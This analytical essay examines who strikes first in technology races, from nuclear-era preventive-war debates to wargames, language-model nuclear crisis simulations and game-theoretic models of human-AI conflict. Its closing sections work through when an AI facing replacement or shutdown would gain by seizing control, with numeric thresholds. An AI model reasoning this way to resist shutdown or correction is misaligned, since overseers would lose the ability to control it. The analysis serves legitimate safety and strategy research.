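No state has yet attacked another to stop its progress in AI. The closest precedent is the nuclear bomb, another technology that governments expected to shift power between states. Several governments debated whether to destroy a rival's programme before it produced a weapon, and a few tried.

### The American monopoly after 1945

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American officials expected to lose this lead because they assumed that Soviet scientists would eventually succeed.

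The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to use its monopoly on atomic bombs while it lasted. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen of his public statements. Until 1947 Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought it would probably give in, and that if it refused, a war in the next year or two might be short because only the West would have atomic bombs. By May 1948 he was less hopeful, and wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

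Scholars disagree about whether to call this preventive war. Perkins describes it as a conditional form of it, while David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a threat meant to prevent a war. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell himself in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he answered "It's entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). The distinction matters less in practice than it seems to, because a leader that issues an ultimatum has to fight or back down if its rival refuses.

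Russell had no power to act on his proposal, but some American officials had similar ideas. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders often spoke of it cryptically. Perkins cites secret Pentagon plans that featured surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought. In a public speech in August 1950, the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, favoured a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech.

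No president adopted the idea. One reason was that the monopoly was weaker than it looked, because the United States had few bombs at first and limited means of delivering them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Gentile also points to a powerful American ideal of never striking the first blow.

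The case is good evidence that a leader may let a temporary monopoly lapse, even when its rival cannot retaliate in kind. It is a poor test of what a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would do, because the United States did not have one. The Soviet Union, the laggard, did not attack either. Its spies had been copying American nuclear secrets since the war, which fits Delaney's view that a laggard able to keep up by theft sees little need for sabotage.

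### Whether to strike China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, a much weaker rival. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, trace the debate through declassified documents. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy its few nuclear facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China into accepting a ban on nuclear tests, from propaganda and sabotage to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They doubted that coercion would work, partly because China might sign a ban and then break it.

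Kennedy wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs thought that Moscow's cooperation could decide whether China gave in quickly or escalated. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. That September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down.

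Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then examined the options in detail. He expected an attack to delay China's bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. The United States might also have missed some of the targets. Above all, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

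On 15 September 1964 the new president, Lyndon Johnson, agreed with his advisers that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked American attack. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson also mention the approaching presidential election and Johnson's wish to avoid a war with China. They think nobody can know what Kennedy, who was assassinated in November 1963, would have done.

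American intelligence about China's nuclear programme was poor, even though spy planes and satellites had photographed its main sites. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and wrongly believed that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had already begun production. In late August 1964, about seven weeks before China's first nuclear test, the CIA predicted that the test would come after the end of the year. An attack that destroyed Baotou but not Lanzhou might have started a war without preventing the test. An attacker in an AI race could make the same mistake if it misjudged which data centres mattered.

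The debate supports Fearon's point that the size of the expected shift matters. Kennedy considered the shift intolerable and looked for ways to attack, while officials who thought it small saw little reason to take the risk. Burr and Richelson conclude that these officials predicted China's behaviour much better than Kennedy did, and that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

### The attacks that took place

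In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Only a handful took place outside an existing war. From 1942 to 1944, for example, Britain and its allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. The Allies feared that Germany was ahead, so this is a rare case in which a side that thought it might be the laggard attacked the supposed leader. But they were already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting one.

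Four later cases are closer to the question of who strikes first in peacetime.

| Target | Attacker | Target's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel, stronger and probably nuclear-armed | None at the time | Reactor destroyed, wider effect disputed |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel, stronger and probably nuclear-armed | None | Reactor not known to have been replaced |
| Iran, cyber sabotage found in 2010 | Probably the United States and Israel, both stronger | No open military attack | Estimates from very little to about two years |
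| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States, both stronger | Missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar | Early estimates from months to two years |

In 1981, an Israeli raid destroyed Osiraq, a reactor that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that many observers regarded as the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could do little in response because it was already at war with Iran, but the raid seems to have made it more determined. Its leaders began a more focused effort to build a bomb, and they were close to being able to build one when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted them. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in that war, but missed others because it did not know they existed or where they were.

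Israel bombed Syria's reactor at al Kibar, built with North Korean help, before it began operating. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. He thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning, and declined. Few leaders condemned Israel when it went ahead. Israel was weaker than the United States, but it bordered Syria and was closer to the threat.

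Stuxnet, the computer worm used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It disabled roughly a thousand machines, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The damage could pass for ordinary faults, as a corrupted training run could, so Iran's government had no warning until someone discovered the worm.

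After the strikes of June 2025, President Trump said Iran's main nuclear sites had been "obliterated". A Reuters report of 22 June contrasted this with the widely held view that bombing can delay a nuclear programme but cannot stop a determined state, because knowledge survives. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy had predicted before the strikes that Iran would try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites, and that attackers might have to return for months or years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the June strikes. That war had wider aims, since it also killed Iran's supreme leader, so it only partly supports his prediction.

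### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

Single cases can mislead, so *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses data on every occasion from 1941 to 2000 when a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Its statistical analysis found that both were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and reproduced the estimate for past violent conflict, which was statistically significant at the 1% level. This confirms the calculation but not Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation of why states attack.

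The 2009 version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's paper found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted substantial risks if the threat seemed serious enough. But Fuhrmann's own survey of cases found that the likely military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation was one reason India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. The findings may conflict partly because the methods differ. If a statistical test counts a cancelled plan in the same way as an attack, it cannot detect the fears that led to the cancellation.

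If these results carry over to AI, an American attack on China is more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. Either country would have a motive, because they fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies sought or built the bomb. But this pattern comes from attacks on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both can.

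### Iran's strikes on data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 are the closest thing so far to a strike on AI infrastructure, though they did not involve a nuclear programme. Early accounts differed about the weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote of "drones or missiles", but Amazon blamed drones, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that debris from a nearby strike, not a direct hit, damaged the site in Bahrain.

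Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers lost access to banking, payment and delivery services. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

Iran's purpose is less clear. Its Revolutionary Guards reportedly said they targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Only debris damaged that site, so the Guards may have come up with this explanation afterwards. The American military does use Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*,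 but it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. None of these accounts suggests that Iran was trying to slow American AI research.

Even so, the case shows that a much weaker state can hit property owned by a nuclear power's companies. American nuclear weapons did not prevent the strike, probably because Iran was already under attack and the sites were outside the United States. American AI data centres in the Gulf would be similarly exposed if a war had already begun, but those in Virginia or Texas would not.

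### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all four peacetime cases, the attacker was the stronger state and had nuclear weapons or probably did. It was defending its lead over a state that was trying to catch up. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the holder of a monopoly is more likely to attack. *Unfair fights*, a study of emerging nuclear capability and preventive conflict, uses bargaining models to reach the compatible conclusion that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, and that a rising state's approach to parity is not especially dangerous. If so, a United States only months ahead of China is less likely to fight a preventive war than one that is years ahead.

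The lack of attacks by laggards is weak evidence that laggards do not want to attack. Fuhrmann points out that Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed South Africa's facilities alone. China is not in that position, since it has skilled hackers and long-range missiles. Some weaker states that had the means considered attacking. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967 but did not carry out the plan. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, during a war already under way, and none landed close to it.

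An AI leader would also be nuclear-armed, and there is no recorded peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed state. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when it considered striking China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict, five years after the first Chinese test. It did not attack, even though it was by far the stronger side. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be bolder, because the United States has more nuclear weapons than China.

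An attacker in an AI race may also have very different fears. When China got the bomb, the United States lost some influence and freedom of action but kept its own deterrent. A laggard that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have more reason to accept the risk of war than Kennedy did. But it would face a far more dispersed target than Israel did in Iraq and Syria, which each had only one main facility.

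## Who escalates first in wargames and simulations?

Researchers also study who strikes first by inventing crises and watching how players behave in them. In a wargame, people act as governments or companies, and a facilitator tells them the results of their decisions. In a computer simulation, programs make the decisions. Either method can show who attacks first when one side is ahead, but the answer depends heavily on how the exercise is designed.

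### What a wargame can and cannot show

Wargames are good at uncovering options. Players who want to win try moves an analyst would not have thought of, and their opponents' reactions show which moves cause alarm. Players also explain their choices. In Root's model of the AI race, which has no human players, mutual sabotage follows from the chosen payoffs. In a wargame, a player might choose sabotage for a reason that no payoff table includes, such as anger over an earlier theft.

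A wargame cannot show how likely an attack is. If laggards attacked in half of all games, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no attack in four games, so a few runs are consistent with a wide range of attack rates. Hundreds of runs would narrow that range, but only for that game and those players. Unlike the players, national leaders have families in the cities at risk and have to stay in office afterwards.

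The choice of players can affect the results as much as the scenario does. If hawkish teams attack in 60% of games and cautious teams in 10%, an organiser who recruits eight hawkish teams and two cautious ones will see attacks in half the games, compared with 20% for two hawkish teams and eight cautious ones. People who volunteer for an exercise about superintelligence probably also take the subject more seriously than most officials do.

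A wargame's designers influence the result through the roles and rules they set. A player with orders to protect the country's lead whatever the consequences will act differently from one who has to win an election. Players cannot choose sabotage if it is not on the list of moves. Facilitators often have to decide within minutes whether an unexpected cyberattack succeeds, and players who see one succeed are likely to try another. The game also stops after a few hours, so players can take risks near the end without facing retaliation.

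### Games with human players

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over about four years. They noticed that international agreements repeatedly emerged and came under strain, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of AI development. These observations do not include a count of which side attacked first. The strain on agreements would be expected from Fearon's commitment problem, but players also lose nothing real when a treaty collapses in a game.

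The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page invites groups to run the project's tabletop exercise or have the project run it for them, so the players are largely people who already care about the subject. A session can last six hours or more. After one game, a participant thought that China, which was in a poor position, could have been bolder, and wanted to see it press for a deal early on. A model with only "attack" and "wait" would leave out that option.

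In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. It draws on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the story a best guess and do not recommend either of its two endings.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead. China gathers its new AI chips in a single zone with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one leading American laboratory, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025). Chinese spies then steal one of OpenBrain's models, and the American president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has cut the zone off from outside networks.

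Theft does not count as a strike, so the leader strikes first in this story, because the laggard has copied its work. That fits the argument that leaders mostly fear being copied. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose this plot, and the story does not include the number of the 25 exercises in which the leader attacked. The project's variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, begins with a four-way race instead.

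In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players are on the American side. They act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players work out what an AI crisis means for the United States, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response. The exercises can show how American officials might talk themselves into or out of an attack, but they cannot show which country would move first because nobody plays the rival.

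*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one such exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers another, about China reaching AGI first. In that exercise, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials with the same intelligence report could therefore recommend different responses if their definitions differed.

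Some players favoured an aggressive response, though not necessarily an attack, that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures are themselves a restraint because they give officials time to object, as Robert Johnson and others did when Washington considered striking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s.

RAND's Breakwater wargame is more relevant to who strikes first, because it is about attacks between the rivals. In such a game, the players' beliefs about when AGI will arrive could largely decide the outcome. Designers could test this by changing only the expected date.

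### Nuclear crises played by language models

Language models can play many more games than busy officials can, and they write down their reasoning each time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

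The two imaginary states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a larger army. The crises were about alliances, resources, survival and shifts in power, not AI. One state in each game played the aggressor.

Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. For his analysis, Payne placed them on a numerical scale:

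- 125: nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert
- 450: using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield
- 850: threatening strategic nuclear strikes
- 1000: all-out nuclear war

The models received only descriptions in words. Territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side won outright once its lead reached five points. Sometimes the simulation replaced a nuclear action with a more violent one to represent an accident. It told only the model that had chosen the original action about the accident.

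### What the losing side did

Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline and nine did not. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak on the scale was 175, a show of nuclear strength. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, used nuclear weapons in all eight, and had a median peak of 900.

In one game with a deadline, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that its rival's resolve "may be cracking", because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won outright. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on what turned out to be the last turn, based on GPT-5.2's record of restraint. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

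If these games are any guide, a leader would be wrong to assume that a laggard will stay patient when time runs out just because it has long been patient. Washington could make this mistake about China, which has tolerated American chip controls since 2022.

All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight games with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios.

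All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing somewhat less extreme actions. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In another game of that scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and reduced the pressure. Both games carried the same danger of pre-emption, and the outcome depended on how the player interpreted it.

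Slow losses led to much less violence in at least one case. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, one side gradually lost ground for 40 turns, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling. This fits the earlier argument that a gradual decline may never make war worthwhile. However, GPT-5.2 was restrained in all its games without a deadline, so the slow pace of the decline may not explain its restraint here.

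In some games, one state was also rising while the other declined. The aggressors escalated faster in these games, and the declining states often said they were acting to protect their reputation. In one game, Claude, as the declining state, announced a show of nuclear strength on turn 40, the last allowed, and then threatened strategic nuclear strikes. It explained that accepting its rival's gains would set off losses around the world.

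### How the rules shaped the results

Payne reports that preventive reasoning appeared in every game about a shift in power, but some of it came from the instructions. The aggressor's instructions included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited when it decided to press ahead.

The instruction also makes the games a poor test of Copeland's claim that rising states should wait. A rising state that believes its opportunity is about to disappear is, in that respect, also declining, so both states had a reason to act early.

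The rules also rewarded escalation. When GPT-5.2 overturned Claude's 3.98-point lead, the balance moved by about nine points in at most two turns. A single threat is unlikely to shift a real dispute that much, since the leader can refuse to give way. A laggard in an AI race could not win back years of lost ground with a threat, although it might gain time.

Retaliation was a weaker deterrent in the simulation than it would have been between real nuclear powers. The rules treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. An attack on the final turn also left the victim no chance to respond, which removed much of the restraint that Fearon describes.

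Still, a final turn resembles a laggard's last chance to stop a leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But GPT-5.2 knew from the scenario when its game would end, whereas a real laggard would have to guess from incomplete intelligence when its last chance would come. The results therefore suggest what a player might do once convinced that time is running out, but not how easily a government would become convinced of that.

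Payne had each model play both states to limit the influence of the roles. The instructions described Beta's leader as unpredictable and fond of risk, and Alpha's as more cautious. The models' habits persisted whichever state they led, so the descriptions of the leaders are less likely to explain the differences between models. However, all the models still faced the same rewards and deadlines.

### Why models are weak evidence about governments

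Changing the model often changed the result more than changing the strategic position did. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while Gemini's game against itself became nuclear on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. In the alliance dispute, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never came close. A researcher who used only one of these models could have concluded that such a crisis was very dangerous or fairly safe, depending on the model.

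The models also behaved unlike any real government so far. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose, in about 7% of decisions, was a return to the starting position. Threats usually failed, with opponents stepping back after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

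Human leaders have been more willing to settle than the models, as Kennedy and Khrushchev were in the Cuban missile crisis. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held the two men back, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. He also considers a more worrying explanation, that human restraint may be partly luck, because no great-power crisis has yet put leaders under enough pressure to abandon it.

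A model's training also influences its behavior, and governments have no close equivalent. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because human raters had rewarded it for avoiding harmful answers, and that deadlines overcame this tendency without removing it. Even under pressure, the model described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. Payne cannot confirm this explanation because only OpenAI knows the details of the model's training.

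Earlier studies found similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were markedly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last weakness especially limits what the models can show about who would strike first in an AI race, because that question depends on distinguishing a frightened laggard from a confident leader.

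An AI that convincingly imitates a state may still not act as a real state would. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which defence attachés from NATO countries dealt with an AI-powered adversary in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The game was meant to test whether such an adversary could credibly simulate a state. If experts find the AI believable, it behaves as they expect a state to behave, but their expectations may be wrong, particularly about a situation as unfamiliar as the approach of superintelligence.

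Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may act differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models in a wider range of scenarios, including nuclear proliferation and arms control. Such tests become more relevant if governments ask models for advice, because an adviser that never recommends a concession could make either side more likely to attack, even if its leaders were cautious.

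### Comparing the exercises

The table separates games from written scenarios and lists only escalation by states. "Escalated first" describes Payne's games imperfectly, because both sides moved at the same time.

| Exercise | Who was ahead | Who escalated first | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Futures exercise, one participant's account | China in a poor position | Not reported | Not reported |
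| *AI 2027*, a written scenario | United States | United States, after a Chinese theft | Cyberattacks |
| Two Moonshots | Open, with a risk that China would reach AGI first | Nobody played China | Some players urged an aggressive response |
| Payne: games about a shift in power | Depended on the scenario and the turn | The aggressor escalated faster | Nuclear threats and use |
| Payne: games with a deadline | Changed during play | The side facing defeat made several of the largest late moves | Nuclear threats and strikes |
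| Payne: GPT-5.2 against itself over an alliance | One side, by a slowly growing margin | Neither side went beyond signalling | Nuclear signalling |

Counting the rows would be a mistake, because the last three come from one simulation and a few writers decided what happened in the third. None of the rows with human players shows a first strike by either the leader or the laggard, so those rows cannot support a claim that one attacks more often.

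The deadline games best support a narrower conclusion, that a player that is behind may gamble when it believes it is about to lose for good, even if it has been cautious until then. They support this only under rules that let a gamble succeed and allowed little retaliation. They provide less evidence about leaders, because no player had the role of a leader that expected its rival to catch up in a few years.

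A fairer comparison would have the same human players go through the same crisis several times, changing only the size of the lead at first, and then only how long it was expected to last. Some teams would play the leader first and others the laggard, so practice would not favour either role. The exercise that Stokes wants Washington to hold could include this comparison, if people who know Chinese politics well played Beijing.

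## Does the answer change when the rivals are companies or AI systems?

No court or police force can enforce agreements between the United States and China, so neither country can fully rely on the other's promises. Companies in the same country have courts and police that can enforce their agreements. An AI system in conflict with its makers has the least protection, because the law treats it as property.

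### Rival companies

A company's lead in AI is usually short, as Kimi K3's quick fall down the rankings suggests. A company that attacked a rival to protect such a lead would gain a few months of extra sales and risk criminal charges.

Having more competitors also weakens the motive to strike. If five equal companies share a market and one of them cripples another, each survivor's share rises from 20% to 25%. The saboteur takes all the legal risk but gets only a quarter of the gain. In a race between two states, the attacker would keep the whole benefit.

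Companies also have law enforcement, which Fearon's gunslingers lacked. A victim can call the police or sue for damages, and a company that expects to decline can merge, sell itself or license a better model under a contract that a court will enforce. Shared suppliers also discourage attacks, because an attack that damaged a chipmaker would hurt the attacker too.

Companies are therefore more likely to use hostile moves other than strikes. A laggard gains most from stealing a model or hiring away the people who built it, because it has the most to learn. A leader gains more from lobbying for rules that make catching up harder. Either may also release a system too early, as the players do in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In that paper's model, the second mover gets almost nothing, which is doubtful for companies as long as courts and competitors remain.

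The law restrains a company only while the state is stronger. If a company gained a decisive strategic advantage, no court could hold it to its contracts, and its rivals would have the same commitment problem that states face.

### When a company becomes a target

The more serious danger to a company comes from foreign governments. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage aimed at a state, but companies own most of the American data centres it would hit. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker and acknowledges that this is a simplification. A foreign government choosing targets might also treat a company as an arm of the American state, as Chinese military analysts did with DeepMind and Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly did with Amazon.

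A company is most exposed to attack if it leads the race, supplies its country's armed forces, or has a model that a rival expects the government to take over. The rival could attack even if it is wrong about all of this. The company has no missiles of its own, so it depends on its government for deterrence.

The company's interests also differ from its country's. Suppose a war would do the country 10,000 units of harm, and faster research would gain a company 10 units but raise the chance of that war by one percentage point. The country's expected loss is 100 units, but the company bears only a small part of it and may go ahead. A company can therefore make its country look like a leader bidding for dominance even if no official chose to make that bid.

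### Humans as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. They would not need their own government to fight, since even loosely coordinated systems could wage something like a civil war. Such models treat an AI as a player with goals, which does not require it to have feelings. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) assumes only that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals.

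In a contest between humans and AI, humans are the leader and expect to be overtaken. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this shift in power: AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. Humans therefore face the same commitment problem as a declining state and have a motive for a preventive attack. The AI may strike first because it expects such an attack.

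An early attack would take little effort from humans, because it might only mean switching a system off. In Fearon's model, with the future discounted by 10% a year, suppose humans have a 99% chance of winning today and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of one year's prize in the fight. They would attack if they expected their chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.2 percentage points. But switching off a useful AI also means losing its benefits. If those were worth five years of the prize, the expected fall would have to be almost 6 points. So the more useful the AI is, the more reason humans have to wait, even as it becomes more dangerous.

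Some disputes are hard to settle by compromise because conceding changes the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, much like a state that gives up a mountain pass.

One reader of Goldstein's post *Will AI and humanity go to war?* objected that a vastly superior AI would be more like a hurricane than a rival, because nobody could negotiate with it. Goldstein excludes such systems from his analysis, so his argument applies only to the possibly short period in which each side could still hurt the other.

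### An AI that expects to be replaced

A rising power normally does better to wait, but an AI may not be able to, because its developer could replace it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that companies routinely replace old software. A company would have good reason to replace an AI whose goals overlapped 40% with its own with one whose goals overlapped 80%. The company would get all the benefit, but if the old AI fought back, everyone else would share the danger.

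The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that this threat could lead an AI to act early, while still fairly weak. Suppose its chance of success is 10% now and would be 50% in five years, but each year there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it or change its goals. It then has only a 17% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it about an 8% chance of success, and acting now is better. If the yearly risk were 20%, waiting would give it about a 16% chance and would be the better choice. The AI is declining as an individual system even though AI technology is advancing.

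A commenter on the post replied that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would be more likely to trade, seek legal rights or argue for its values than to attempt a takeover, which would probably fail. Another commenter doubted that AI systems will have fixed goals to protect. If either is right, the threat of replacement gives an AI much less reason to attack.

Salib and Goldstein model the two motives as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that an attacker can take over its opponent's resources.

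### A game of trust and pre-emption

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies an AGI that humans might shut down. The AGI earns a reward of 1 each period it operates, and each period there is a fixed chance *p* that humans will shut it down for good. It can remove that risk by seizing control, but it would lose one period's reward and a further *C*. If a reward of 1 next period is worth *γ* today, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) and seizing control is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

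If an AI's discount factor *γ* is 0.9 and its risk of being shut down, *p*, is 10% per period, cooperating is worth about 5.3 and seizing control is worth 9 − *C*, where *C* is the cost of fighting. The AI gains by fighting if *C* is below about 3.7. A more patient AI, with *γ* at 0.99, would accept a cost of almost 49 to escape a shutdown risk of only 1% per period. An AI with *γ* at 0.5 would not fight even if *p* were 50%.

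The humans and the AI choose at the same time, and the humans can either trust the AI or shut it down first. Saklakov describes most payoffs only as high or low, so the numbers in the table are illustrative. The table lists the human payoff first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust it | 10, 5.3 | −100, 9 − *C* |
| Humans shut it down first | 4, 0 | −20, 1 |

If *C* is 3, the AI gets 6 by fighting humans who trust it but only 5.3 by cooperating. Humans who know this will try to shut it down, and the AI will resist. Conflict is then the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side would do better by changing its choice alone.

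If *C* is 5, the AI gets only 4 from fighting humans who trust it, so there are two equilibria. In one, humans trust and the AI cooperates, and in the other, each attacks because it expects the other to. Saklakov says the game has two equilibria, but his main theorem shows that the peaceful one exists only if the AI would be worse off fighting.

Changes in the AI's incentives can therefore create or remove the peaceful equilibrium. With *C* at 3, cutting the shutdown risk from 10% to 5% raises the value of cooperating to 6.9, and peace becomes possible. Whether the two sides reach it depends on their beliefs. With the numbers in the table, humans should trust the AI only if they think its chance of fighting is below about 7%. If the harm to them from losing control were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be about 0.6%. Fear could lead humans to shut down an AI that had no intention of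 fighting.

### Where the model is weak

Saklakov assumes that an AI that tries to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant being shut down, an AI with *γ* at 0.99, *p* at 1% and *C* at 10 would fight only if its chance of success was above about 61%. Early systems' chances would probably be well below that. He also keeps the AI's strength constant, so his model leaves out the shift in power that gives humans a motive to strike in Goldstein's account.

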